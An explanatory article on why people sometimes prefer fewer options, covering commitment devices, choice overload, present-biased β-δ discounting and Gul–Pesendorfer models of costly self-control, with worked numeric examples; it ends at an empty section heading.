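# Temptation, demand for commitment and when fewer options make people better off

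## Why fewer options could ever be better

In economics, a preference for commitment is a wish to limit one's own later options. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) lists everyday ways people act on it, such as cutting up their credit cards, keeping no alcohol in the house, or renting a motel room for the day to get some writing done. The preference interests economists and philosophers because it conflicts with the assumption, in most theories of choice, that an extra option can never leave a person worse off.

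A diner is choosing between two neighboring restaurants with the same prices and the same menu, except that one also serves chocolate cake. She has nothing against cake, but she picks the restaurant without it because she expects that otherwise she would either order it and regret it or spend the evening trying not to order it.

The best-known story of this kind is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and live. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song he begs, and they do as he told them. Economists still use the image. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) studies a locked savings account in the Philippines.

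### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

The diner chooses a restaurant early in the evening and a dish at the table. Economists treat the choice of restaurant as a choice among menus, where a menu is the set of options from which a person will choose later (philosophers more often call it an opportunity set). David Kreps introduced this two-stage set-up in 1979, and the later work on temptation that Lipman and Pesendorfer survey in *Temptation* (2011) builds on it.

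For a person without temptations the earlier stage adds nothing of interest. She will pick the best dish from whatever menu she has, so a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best dish. Write u(a) for the value of a dish a, and V(A) for the value of a menu A. Then V(A) is simply the largest u(a) among the dishes in A. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture notes, derives from this that she can never lose by gaining an option. Add a new dish x to the menu. If x is better than everything already there, she will choose it, and the menu has improved. If some dish already there is at least as good, she will ignore x, and the menu is worth what it was worth before. In symbols:

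V(A ∪ {x}) = max{V(A), u(x)} ≥ V(A)

If a diner values soup at 4 and fish at 6, a menu with both is worth 6 to her. Adding a cake worth 3 leaves the menu's value at 6, and adding one worth 9 raises it to 9. Adding the cake can't lower the menu's value, whatever the cake is worth to her.

Kreps stated the same idea as a condition on preferences. If one menu is at least as good as another, then merging the two gives a menu exactly as good as the better one. The diner breaks this condition because she prefers a menu of soup and fish to a menu of only cake, but likes a menu of all three less than soup and fish alone.

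Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a man who struggles to control how much he eats. If a restaurant serves a high-calorie meal, he orders it, just as a man who happily eats rich food would. The two differ only in their earlier choice of restaurant, because the man who struggles avoids places that serve such meals.

Uncertainty about one's own future tastes further strengthens the case for larger menus. In Dean's example, a person chooses now between drinks menus for the first of March. Suppose cocoa will be worth 10 to her on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, lemonade will be worth the reverse, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely. A menu with only one of the drinks is worth 6 on average, while a menu with both is worth 10, because she can choose after seeing the weather. She would lose this flexibility if she gave up one of the drinks to avoid being tempted by it. Schmidt (2025), in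 *Do we have too much choice?*, counts such uncertainty among several reasons to value choice. Schmidt argues that people change, and typically underestimate how much they will change, so they have better reason than they think to avoid irreversible commitments.

The economist Robert Sugden holds that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their preferences are coherent. He calls this principle the opportunity criterion. People like the diner, who ask for less opportunity, are the obvious problem for this view.

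### Four reasons for wanting a smaller menu

The argument that a person can simply ignore an unwanted option assumes that her ranking of the options stays the same between the two stages, that considering and rejecting options doesn't make her worse off, and that nobody else behaves differently because the option exists. In his 1988 chapter *Is More Choice Better Than Less?*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin denied the argument's conclusion that an extra option can't make her worse off. There are at least four largely unrelated ways to deny it.

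A diner may prefer a shorter menu because of temptation. A temptation is an option that a person, judging beforehand, would rather not take or not have to resist. Dean illustrates both reasons with a dieter who prefers a restaurant offering fish and salad to one offering fish, salad and a burger. The dieter may fear that he will eat the burger, or he may be confident of ordering the salad either way but want to avoid the effort of resisting. One family of economic models assumes that preferences change when the time comes to choose, and another assumes that resisting temptation takes effort.

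Strategic commitment is a way to gain an advantage over someone else. The classic treatment is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Merely saying so proves nothing, so he makes an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. By giving up his freedom to pay more, the buyer may have saved as much as $4,000.

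Schelling points out that the bet is useless unless the seller knows about it, and that the seller may be able to find the third party and pay a modest sum for the buyer's release. The story doesn't involve weakness of will. The buyer would have been happy to keep the option of paying $19,000 if the seller could not have known that he had it.

Having fewer options can also protect a person from other people's demands. Someone who keeps her savings where she cannot withdraw them can truthfully tell her brother that she has nothing to lend. Bryan and colleagues report strong evidence from developing countries that people want commitment devices because of their spouses, relatives and neighbours. They group this motive with Schelling's, since in both cases a person restricts herself to manage others, and they leave both out of their definition of a commitment device. A rough test is whether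 the saver would still want the restriction if she lived alone on an island, which she would only if she was protecting the savings from herself.

The remaining reason is that comparing options takes time and attention, and a long enough list might leave a person tired, unsure, or unwilling to choose at all.

From here on, the subject is temptation, the only one of the four explanations in which a person has to be protected from her own later choice. The others remain important as rival explanations. A saver who accepts a locked account may be worried about her own spending or about her brother, and her acceptance alone does not show which. Bryan and colleagues note that either motive would lead people to want to be locked in.

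### Too many jams

Popular writing often conflates temptation with choice overload, psychologists' term for the supposed harm from having too many options. The evidence for choice overload began with experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave every shopper who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, against 30% at the smaller one. In a companion experiment with chocolates, people who chose from 30 were less satisfied with their pick than people who chose from 6 (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale), and far fewer of them took chocolates rather than money as payment for taking part.

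Those differences are very large, but they have not held up as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Results varied between experiments, with some showing strong overload and others the opposite. People who already knew what they liked, or who knew the product well, did better with more to choose from. Published studies were also somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to find overload.

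Later meta-analyses tried to explain that variation. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult decision task, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to decide with little effort. After allowing for these conditions, it found a significant overall effect, contrary to the 2010 result. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the size of the effect varies substantially with similar conditions and with what the experimenter measures. More options can also help, as in *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), where offering donors more charities improved both donations and the donors' experience.

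So large assortments hurt some people in some circumstances, and shops and charities would do well to test theirs. Temptation is a different problem with different remedies. A good label or a shop assistant can help someone overwhelmed by 24 jams, and her present and later selves don't disagree about which jam to buy. The diner is troubled by one tempting option, the cake, rather than by the number of options, so adding twenty soups to the menu would not bother her.

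### Binding oneself, and having others do it

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person enters voluntarily and that removes some of their own later options or makes them harder or more expensive to choose. Bryan and colleagues could not define the term in one line and needed several pages, because so much depends on motive. Many ordinary purchases, such as a concert ticket bought in advance, restrict later choices, but people don't usually make them to control their own behaviour. A season pass to the opera may be a commitment device if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to stop her husband from going to a football game. This is a problem for economists, who prefer to study what people choose without having to ask why.

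Commitment devices also differ in how firmly they hold. A hard commitment has a material penalty or a real block behind it, such as a savings account on which the saver loses the interest if she misses a monthly deposit. A soft commitment relies on a label, a promise or the discomfort of breaking it. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", from which the saver can withdraw whenever she likes. The difference is one of degree, and in the hardest commitments the penalty is so high that the option is gone altogether, as it was for Ulysses. Bryan and colleagues observed that soft commitments seemed to be more common in practice, although economic theory did little to explain them.

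In all of these cases, people restrict themselves. A city that banned chocolate cake would also shorten the diner's menu, and she might be grateful, but a man who enjoys one slice a week would lose something and gain nothing. Accepting a voluntary device is at least some evidence that a person wants the restriction, while a ban provides no such evidence. For the same reason, good results among people who signed up for a device are weak evidence of how it would affect people who turned it down.

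The *Odyssey* has both kinds of restriction. Ulysses asked to be tied up, but his crew did not ask for the wax he put in their ears to block out the song. Even his own restriction depended on other people. When he begged for release, the crew kept him tied up against his will, and their only justification was what he had told them earlier that day. Hard commitments usually require somebody, if only a bank, to refuse the person later.

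### Three senses of "better off"

Whether the diner is better off without cake depends on when she is asked. At six o'clock she says yes. At the table, if she saw a slice of cake, she might well say no. The next morning she could be pleased with herself or wish she had eaten the cake. A person's judgements beforehand, at the moment of choosing and afterwards are three different standards, and a commitment can pass one and fail another. Economists who study commitment often rely on the judgement made beforehand. They use the term "long-run criterion" for judging welfare by the preferences a person has while all the consequences still lie in the future.

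Bryan and colleagues give the example of a runner named Rachel. Before a ten-mile training run, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. Let B be the true benefit of running and C its true cost. Before setting out, Rachel estimates the benefit at B₀ and the cost at a lower C₀. On the road, she will estimate the benefit at B₁ and the cost at a higher C₁, so without a contract she would walk. She signs because she foresees this.

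The contract helps Rachel if two conditions hold. First, the penalty must be large enough to keep her running, which requires B₁ + 1000 > C₁. If it is too small, she walks anyway and loses $1,000. Second, she must have been right that running was worth it, meaning B > C. If she was wrong, the contract makes her run ten miles that she would have done better to walk. An observer cannot tell the good case from this last one, because Rachel signs and runs in both.

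Rachel was calm and in no pain when she planned ahead, which is a reason to trust that decision. But on the road she has fresher information about how unpleasant running is, and when she planned she may have forgotten how much it hurt last time. Economists have dealt with this conflict in two ways. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat both decisions as correct for the circumstances in which she made them. Because she signed first, they conclude that signing improved her welfare. Others call one decision a mistake and judge her welfare by the other, so they have to justify which one they discard.

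Asking Rachel afterwards does not settle the matter either. If pain fades from memory, she will tend to favour the run when surveyed a month later, for the same reason she did when planning. If she walked and lost $1,000, she may well say she regrets the contract, even if signing it was a reasonable bet at the time.

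## Temptation as a preference that changes when the moment comes

Rachel, the runner who promised a friend $1,000 if she walked, had a lower opinion of running once she was on the road. One family of economic models treats temptation as a similar change, except that the person learns nothing new between planning and acting. Someone tempted by cake knows all along how good it will taste and how she will feel the next morning. Her preference changes only because the meal has arrived and she gives extra weight to the present.

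Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans the best way to use up a fixed stock of something over time will keep to her plan when she reconsiders it along the way, if nothing unexpected happens. He answered that in general she will not. She may look forward to drinking champagne next 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. But if she also values the champagne less because it is far off, its value to her rises as the day gets closer, and it can overtake things she had ranked above it.

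Strotz showed that a person is sure to keep to her plan only if each extra year of waiting multiplies the value of a pleasure by the same fraction, which economists call exponential discounting. If the fraction is 0.9, then in 1956 she values a pleasure in 1958 at nine tenths of the same pleasure in 1957. She still does when 1957 comes, so she has no reason to divide her pleasures between the two years differently. Under any other pattern, the relative value of the two years changes as they approach, which gives her a reason to change her plan.

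Strotz suspected that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue whatever is close in time, and that upbringing trains some of them out of it. One of his examples is the US Army, which attracted volunteers who wanted to put off serving by offering them a furlough that began the day they enlisted. A person who foresees the problem can bind herself in advance, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz bound himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although this meant giving up interest. He thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

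### The β-δ model

Most economists now model this with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 to describe how a generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. In the 1990s David Laibson applied the formula to one person at different dates. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), he concluded that such a person has a motive to constrain her own later choices, and he studied how she could do so by holding savings in assets that are slow to sell.

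Write uₜ for how well things go for her in period t. Looking ahead from that period, she values the whole future at

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and discounts the future by the same proportion for each further period of waiting. The factor β, when it is below 1, applies a single extra discount to everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Psychologists had described discounting with a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Economists call the β-δ formula quasi-hyperbolic because it has a similar early drop but is exponential after that.

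O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), coined the term "present-biased preferences" for the preferences of people like this. They imagine offering someone a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, because both dates are in the future and β multiplies both amounts of work and cancels out. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight hours are multiplied by β, so anyone whose β is below 7/8 puts the job off.

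### A treat on Tuesday

Suppose a treat gives pleasure worth 6 when eaten on Tuesday and does harm worth 8 on Wednesday. Take β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that a person counts everything after today at half weight and doesn't otherwise mind waiting. On Monday both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, and she values eating the treat at

0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1

She plans to refuse it. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate and only the harm gets half weight:

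6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2

So she eats it. She has not forgotten Wednesday, and she made no arithmetical mistake on either day.

Taking the treat off the menu saves her a net loss of 8 − 6 = 2, counting every day equally. If she can foresee on Monday what she will do on Tuesday, she would pay to have it removed. Her present bias limits what she would pay on Monday to 1, because she counts that day's fee at full weight and the future saving of 2 at half. She would agree on Monday to pay up to 2 on Tuesday, because she would then count the fee at half too.

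On Tuesday she would pay up to 2 to have the treat back. A shopkeeper could charge her on Monday for the restriction and again on Tuesday for lifting it, so a block is worth buying only from someone who will refuse to lift it. A penalty or tax of more than 2 on the treat would stop her just as well.

With pleasure at 6 and β at 0.5, she changes her mind whenever the harm is between 6 and 12. Below 6 she wants the treat on both days, and above 12 she turns it down on both days without help. If β were 0.9, she would change her mind only if the harm were between 6 and about 6.7. A mild present bias therefore gives her a use for commitment only when the harm is slightly larger than the pleasure, and a single lapse then leaves her only slightly worse off.

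### What she expects of herself

On Monday, the value of a block depends on what she thinks she will do without it. Economists call a person sophisticated if she fully foresees her present bias, and naive if she expects to behave tomorrow exactly as she now wants to. O'Donoghue and Rabin thought real people were somewhere in between. They pointed to alcohol clinics, "fat farms" and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that tie up money until December) as signs of foresight. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

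O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, allowed for partial naivety by adding a second parameter, β̂, which is the β a person believes she will have in the future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and a naive one has β̂ = 1. A partially naive person falls in between, because she knows she will be tempted but underestimates how much.

On Monday, then, she predicts that the treat will be worth 6 − 8β̂ to her on Tuesday, which is positive only if β̂ is less than 0.75. Her true β is 0.5 in every row below, so she eats the treat on Tuesday if nothing stops her.

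| Believed value β̂ | Predicted value of the treat on Tuesday | What she expects to do | Most she would pay on Monday for a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 | eat it | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | eat it | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | just resist | 0 |
| 1 (naive) | −2 | resist easily | 0 |

As she gets more optimistic, her willingness to pay stays at 1 and then drops suddenly to zero, because she sees a block as either necessary or pointless. The drop is sudden partly because the example assumes she is certain about how she will behave. If she thought there was a one in four chance that she would give in, she would pay up to 0.25. Still, people who badly need a commitment may see no use for one, so an observer can infer little about need from a refusal to buy. Partial naivete causes a different problem when the device is a penalty, since the person at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.5 to stop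 her from giving in.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimated both numbers in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, using 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members how often they would come over the next four weeks at various payments per visit, from nothing to $12, and what those payments would be worth to them. Then they gave some members the payments and counted visits. Someone who expects to come 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8 if she only wants the money. If she values it at more, she also wants an incentive to go. On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, so they had some idea that they would go less than they wanted to. They also came less often than they had forecast.

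From these answers, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average believed value of 0.84. On Monday, someone with these values would predict that the treat will be worth −0.72 to her on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she would find it worth 1.6. Some members first got a reminder of their own past attendance and a warning that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. Their believed value was 0.78, compared with 0.86 for members who didn't get this information. That is more realistic, but still too high for them to see any need for a block in the treat example. These estimates are averages for one gym and one activity, so they may not apply elsewhere. Still, the wide gap between 0.55 and 0.84 suggests that demand for commitment will understate how often people are tempted.

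A person who can't bind herself may be worse off for seeing herself more clearly. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film, to use on one of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. With β at 0.5, a naive person skips the first two, expecting to wait for the last. On the third Saturday she compares 8 now with half of 13 and gives in. A sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would be choosing between 5 now and half of 8, and she would go then. On the first Saturday the choice is therefore 3 now or half of 5, and she uses her coupon on the worst film. She would rather commit to the last one, but she has no way to do so.

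Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. In the companion example, she has to write a report on one of the same four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The naive person puts it off three times, each time sure that she'll do it next week, and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday because she can see that she would otherwise delay until the last. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a more general result. When costs are immediate, even a tiny present bias can greatly harm a naive person, since many small delays add up, but when rewards are immediate, it can greatly harm a sophisticated person instead.

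### Which self should count

Calling the treat a loss of 2 relies on the long-run criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin formalise this criterion by adding a fictitious period before the first one, in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. Judged from that period, the treat is worth 6 − 8 = −2.

The invented period matters because on a real Monday she can face an immediate temptation. She is impartial about Tuesday's treat, but if she is offered a treat to eat that same day, with the harm still to come, she will take it. Commitments made on Monday can serve Monday's appetite too. Strotz asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and that sale would bind him as much as a savings plan would. The justification for the long-run criterion therefore has to be that the planner has nothing immediate at stake, not merely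 that the plan came first.

One reason to favor a person's long-run preferences over their preferences in the moment of temptation is that the choice in the moment may be a mistake. George Akerlof's 1991 account of procrastination treats the extra weight on today as an illusion, in which today's costs are vivid and so loom larger than they do in the person's true preferences. If β reflects this illusion, correcting for it is no more paternalistic than giving someone glasses. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead emphasize that present-biased people pursue immediate gratification day after day, so they hold the long-run view of any given day's choice at nearly every date except that day.

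Strotz did not think there was a clear answer to whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and weighing one against another is like weighing the interests of different people. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers living off an estate. The oldest brother always divides the income, and one brother dies each year, oldest first. Each head of the family would like to restrict the next one's choices, but nothing in the comparison shows which brother's division is right.

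A more cautious test ranks one outcome above another only if the person would agree at every date. Economists call this the multi-self Pareto criterion, after the standard test for groups of people. It can't rank eating the treat against going without, because Monday's self and Tuesday's self disagree. They disagree for any harm between 6 and 12, so the test wouldn't count even a treat that did harm of 11.9 for a pleasure of 6 as worse than going without. That is roughly why O'Donoghue and Rabin find the test too strong. But it does show that the naive person who writes her report on the fourth Saturday does worse, by the standards she holds on all four Saturdays, than if she had written it on the second. Procrastination can therefore be a loss whichever self counts, whereas eating the treat is a loss only if Monday's view outranks Tuesday's.

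Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not divide the person into selves and work from choices alone. On their test, one option is better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. She refuses the treat when choosing on Monday and takes it when choosing on Tuesday, so neither option is better. Bernheim and Rangel accept this result because her choices conflict. An economist who reports a loss of 2 has added something that is not in those choices.

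They do allow some choices to be thrown out, and the treat is a good test of the grounds they consider. One is to count dates: she takes the long-run view on many dates and the short-run view on one, so perhaps the majority should rule. But analysts can add as many dates as they like, and if what counts is how often she actually faces each kind of choice, decisions on the spot may well be more common. Another is to let her decide which of her choices should count. But if she does that on Monday, for example, she is again deciding in advance, and the question was whether decisions made in advance deserve priority.

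Bernheim and Rangel put more trust in evidence that a person misread her options. American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, though they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would take that step as evidence of what they want. Bernheim and Rangel argue that some addiction works similarly. Repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when familiar cues are present, so choices made around those cues are poor evidence of welfare. This gives a principled reason to side with the planner in some cases, but not obviously in the case of the treat, where by construction she sees both the 6 and the 8 correctly on Tuesday and cares less about the 8. The answer depends on whether β represents failing to attend to Wednesday or attending to it and not minding much. Brain data might help to distinguish the two, but, as Zhu (2026) argues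 in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, no measurement can determine the standard of welfare itself.

The plan made in advance may be the mistaken one. Despite his doubts, Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the restriction starts a couple of years later, because nobody is better placed than Mr. Smith to weigh the Mr. Smith of 1960 against the Mr. Smith of 1970. Bernheim and Rangel describe the opposite position, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it from a distance. On that view, plans made two years ahead would be the least trustworthy.

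The treat example can be changed to fit that view. Suppose the person has no present bias (β = 1) but on Monday underestimates the pleasure, expecting 6 when it is really 9. On Monday she values the treat at 6 − 8 = −2 and plans to refuse. On Tuesday she values it at 9 − 8 = 1 and eats it. If she knows from past weeks that she tends to give in, and blames weakness, she will even pay for a block. She behaves exactly like the present-biased person, but the block now leaves her 1 worse off instead of 2 better off.

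Experience should help tell the two apart. Someone who has eaten the treat every Tuesday for a year has had plenty of chances to learn that it is better than she thinks on Mondays. If she still wants it removed from her options, the case for present bias is stronger. That case is weaker for things she has done once or never, such as retiring, and for feelings that people remember poorly, like Rachel's tired legs.

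## Temptation as the effort of resisting

In the β-δ model, a person who is sure she will refuse a treat has no reason to want it removed, because a treat she doesn't eat doesn't affect her. The model therefore can't explain Dean's dieter, who is confident he will order the salad but would still prefer a menu without the burger. Explaining his preference requires a model in which an option can make people worse off even if they don't choose it.

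Economists build such models from choices between menus, beginning with people who like having more options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, described a person for whom a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu inside it, and who may like two menus combined better than either alone. He called this a preference for flexibility. Someone who picks a drinks menu before she knows the weather has this preference. Kreps proved that anyone with such preferences chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the best it offers under each taste she might turn out to have. An extra option can raise some terms in that sum and can't lower any, so uncertainty about future tastes can explain why people keep options open, but not why anyone would want to close one.

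### Lunch, seen from the morning

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows she will crave the hamburger at noon. In the morning she ranks three restaurants, one serving only the vegetarian meal, one serving only hamburgers and one serving both.

Suppose a person prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves only burgers. If nothing tempts her, a restaurant that serves both is as good as the salad place. If she expects to give in, it is only as good as the burger place. She may also rank it strictly between the other two, and the β-δ model cannot produce this ranking if she is certain how she will behave. Gul and Pesendorfer read the ranking as a sign of self-control. She expects to eat the salad, so she prefers the mixed restaurant to the burger place, but resisting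 the burger will take effort, so she likes the salad place better still.

They turned this into a general rule, which they called set betweenness:

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and A ∪ B is the menu with everything from both A and B. The rule follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option that a person doesn't choose can never make her better off, and only the most tempting option on a menu can make her worse off. Suppose she would choose something in A from the combined menu, but the most tempting option on it is in B. She would do at least as well choosing the same thing from A alone, where there is less to resist. The combined menu is at least as good as B, because she could pick whatever she would have picked from B and face the same temptation.

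Someone with a preference for flexibility can break the rule. Cocoa and lemonade were worth 6 each on separate menus, but a menu offering both was worth 10, when the rule requires 6.

### The cost of saying no

Gul and Pesendorfer added three standard assumptions: the person can rank all menus consistently, tiny changes to a menu don't make its value jump, and mixing two menus with the same third one in a lottery doesn't reverse their order. They proved that a person satisfies all four conditions exactly when she values menus by this formula:

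U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maximums run over every meal on the menu A. The function u is her commitment ranking, the value of a meal when it is the only one available. The function v measures how tempting each meal is. She chooses the meal x with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two rankings. The last term is the highest v on the menu, whether or not she eats that meal. The difference between it and v(x) is her cost of self-control, which is zero if she eats the most tempting meal.

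Suppose the salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 4. The table shows what happens as the burger becomes more tempting.

| v of the burger | u + v of the salad | u + v of the burger | She eats | Value of the menu with both | Loss from having the burger there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | salad | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | salad | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | salad | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
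| 8 | 10 | 12 | burger | 12 − 8 = 4 | 6 |

When v is 3, she resists, but having the burger on the menu still leaves her worse off by 3. A smaller menu can therefore help someone who never gives in. The loss grows steadily until v reaches 6, where she is indifferent between the two meals. Above that, she eats the burger, so the loss stays at 6 however strong the temptation. In the treat example, by contrast, a person would pay either nothing or the full amount for a block.

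How often people give in can be a poor guide to how much temptation harms them. The woman in the third row always eats the salad and loses 5 each time. Suppose a second woman gives the burger a u of 9 and a v of 2. She always eats it, because its u + v is 11 and the salad's is 10, but the menu is worth 9 to her, so she loses 1. Gul and Pesendorfer define separate measures of self-control and of the preference for commitment, and show that the two can vary independently.

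An observer who sees a woman eating salad at lunch cannot tell whether she is resisting a craving, but can infer it from her choices between menus that morning. Suppose she values a menu of salad and burger at 7 and a menu of salad and pizza at 5, and prefers each of these to having only the burger or only the pizza. She would eat the salad from either menu, so the pizza must be more tempting than the burger by 2. Gul and Pesendorfer get numbers like these, instead of only a ranking, by letting menus contain lotteries.

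The older model of changing preferences is a limiting case of this one. Lipman and Pesendorfer explain that as v is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, resisting takes more and more effort, until she always takes the most tempting option. In the morning she then values each menu by what she will eat from it, as Strotz's planner does.

### Two snacks and a frozen yogurt

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, objected that set betweenness excludes some ordinary temptations. In their first example, a dieter wants to eat broccoli but may be tempted by chocolate cake or potato chips. Each day she is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty, and she can't tell in advance which. Broccoli is worth 3 to her and either snack is worth 0. If the menu is broccoli and cake, she eats the broccoli without effort on days she craves salt and gives in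 on days she craves sugar, so the menu is worth 1.5 on average. A menu of broccoli and chips is also worth 1.5. If the menu has both snacks, she gives in every day, so it is worth 0. Set betweenness would require this combined menu to be worth 1.5, like the two smaller menus.

Two snacks might also be worse than one because resisting both takes more effort. Dekel and colleagues model this too, though they point out that, oddly, a dieter in their model who gives in to the cake still spends effort resisting the chips. Gul and Pesendorfer had noted that their rule excludes cumulative and unpredictable temptation. They left these out so that any difference from the standard model would be due to temptation alone.

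In the second example, adding a tempting option helps. The dieter faces broccoli and ice cream, and someone adds low-fat frozen yogurt. She may well prefer the longer menu, because on a bad day the yogurt will satisfy her with less harm to her diet. She may also prefer a menu of broccoli and yogurt to one with yogurt alone, since on a good day she will eat the broccoli. Both preferences seem reasonable, but Gul and Pesendorfer's formula does not allow her to have both. If adding broccoli to the yogurt helps her, the formula implies that she would certainly choose broccoli over yogurt. She would then never eat the yogurt when broccoli was available, so adding it to the menu of broccoli and ice cream could only give her something else to resist.

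Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker conditions. The first is that every menu contains some item a person would be at least as happy to have alone as to have the whole menu. The second is roughly that if adding an item improves a menu, she must sometimes choose that item. The resulting formula averages over several possible states of temptation, each with its own probability and cost of self-control. In this version, a person who wants protection from ice cream may be better off with more options, provided they are the right ones.

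### A patient self and an impulsive one

A second approach derives a person's choices from a conflict within her. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) represents a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of whom cares only about the current moment. In each period, the long-run self can exert effort to change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self acts. A decision that affects only later options makes no difference to the short-run self, so the long-run self can influence that decision with almost no effort. This makes commitment attractive, because keeping cake out of the house on Monday takes much less effort than refusing it on Tuesday.

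This model gives the same formula as Gul and Pesendorfer's if the cost of self-control is proportional to the pleasure given up. Fudenberg and Levine think the cost rises faster than that, and they cite a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. Subjects memorised either a two-digit or a seven-digit number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were on the table, 41% of those remembering two digits chose cake, against 63% of those remembering seven. With photographs, the figures were 42% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. Fudenberg and Levine take this as a sign that memorising and resisting draw on the same limited resource. Psychologists now disagree about the wider claim that self-control runs down with use.

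The choice of yogurt has another explanation if each further bit of resistance takes more effort than the last. A dieter may choose broccoli when the only alternative is yogurt, but yogurt when ice cream is also available, because resisting both takes too much effort. The original model's predictions depended too much on the exact timing of decisions. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) identified this technical flaw and fixed it by having the short-run self care a little about the future.

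### The same ranking from two different people

Suppose that in the morning someone would give up 3 to have the burger taken off the menu. She may expect that resisting it would take an effort of 3. Or she may never exert self-control and be unsure how strong her temptation will be. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) proves that every ranking of menus produced by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula could also come from someone of the second kind.

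In the salad and burger example, the second person's lunch is whichever meal has the higher v + Au, where A is the weight on her morning view that day. A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the burger's v is 3, the burger scores 3 + 4A and the salad 10A, so she eats the salad when A is above one half. She gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. The menu is worth as much to her as to the person who always resists, and the same is true of every other menu.

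These two people would always choose the same restaurants, but at the mixed restaurant one would never eat a burger and the other would eat one every second visit. Removing the burger would give the first person peace of mind and the second a better diet. Telling the two kinds of people apart requires seeing what they do when they don't get the restriction they asked for, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

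### A story in an envelope

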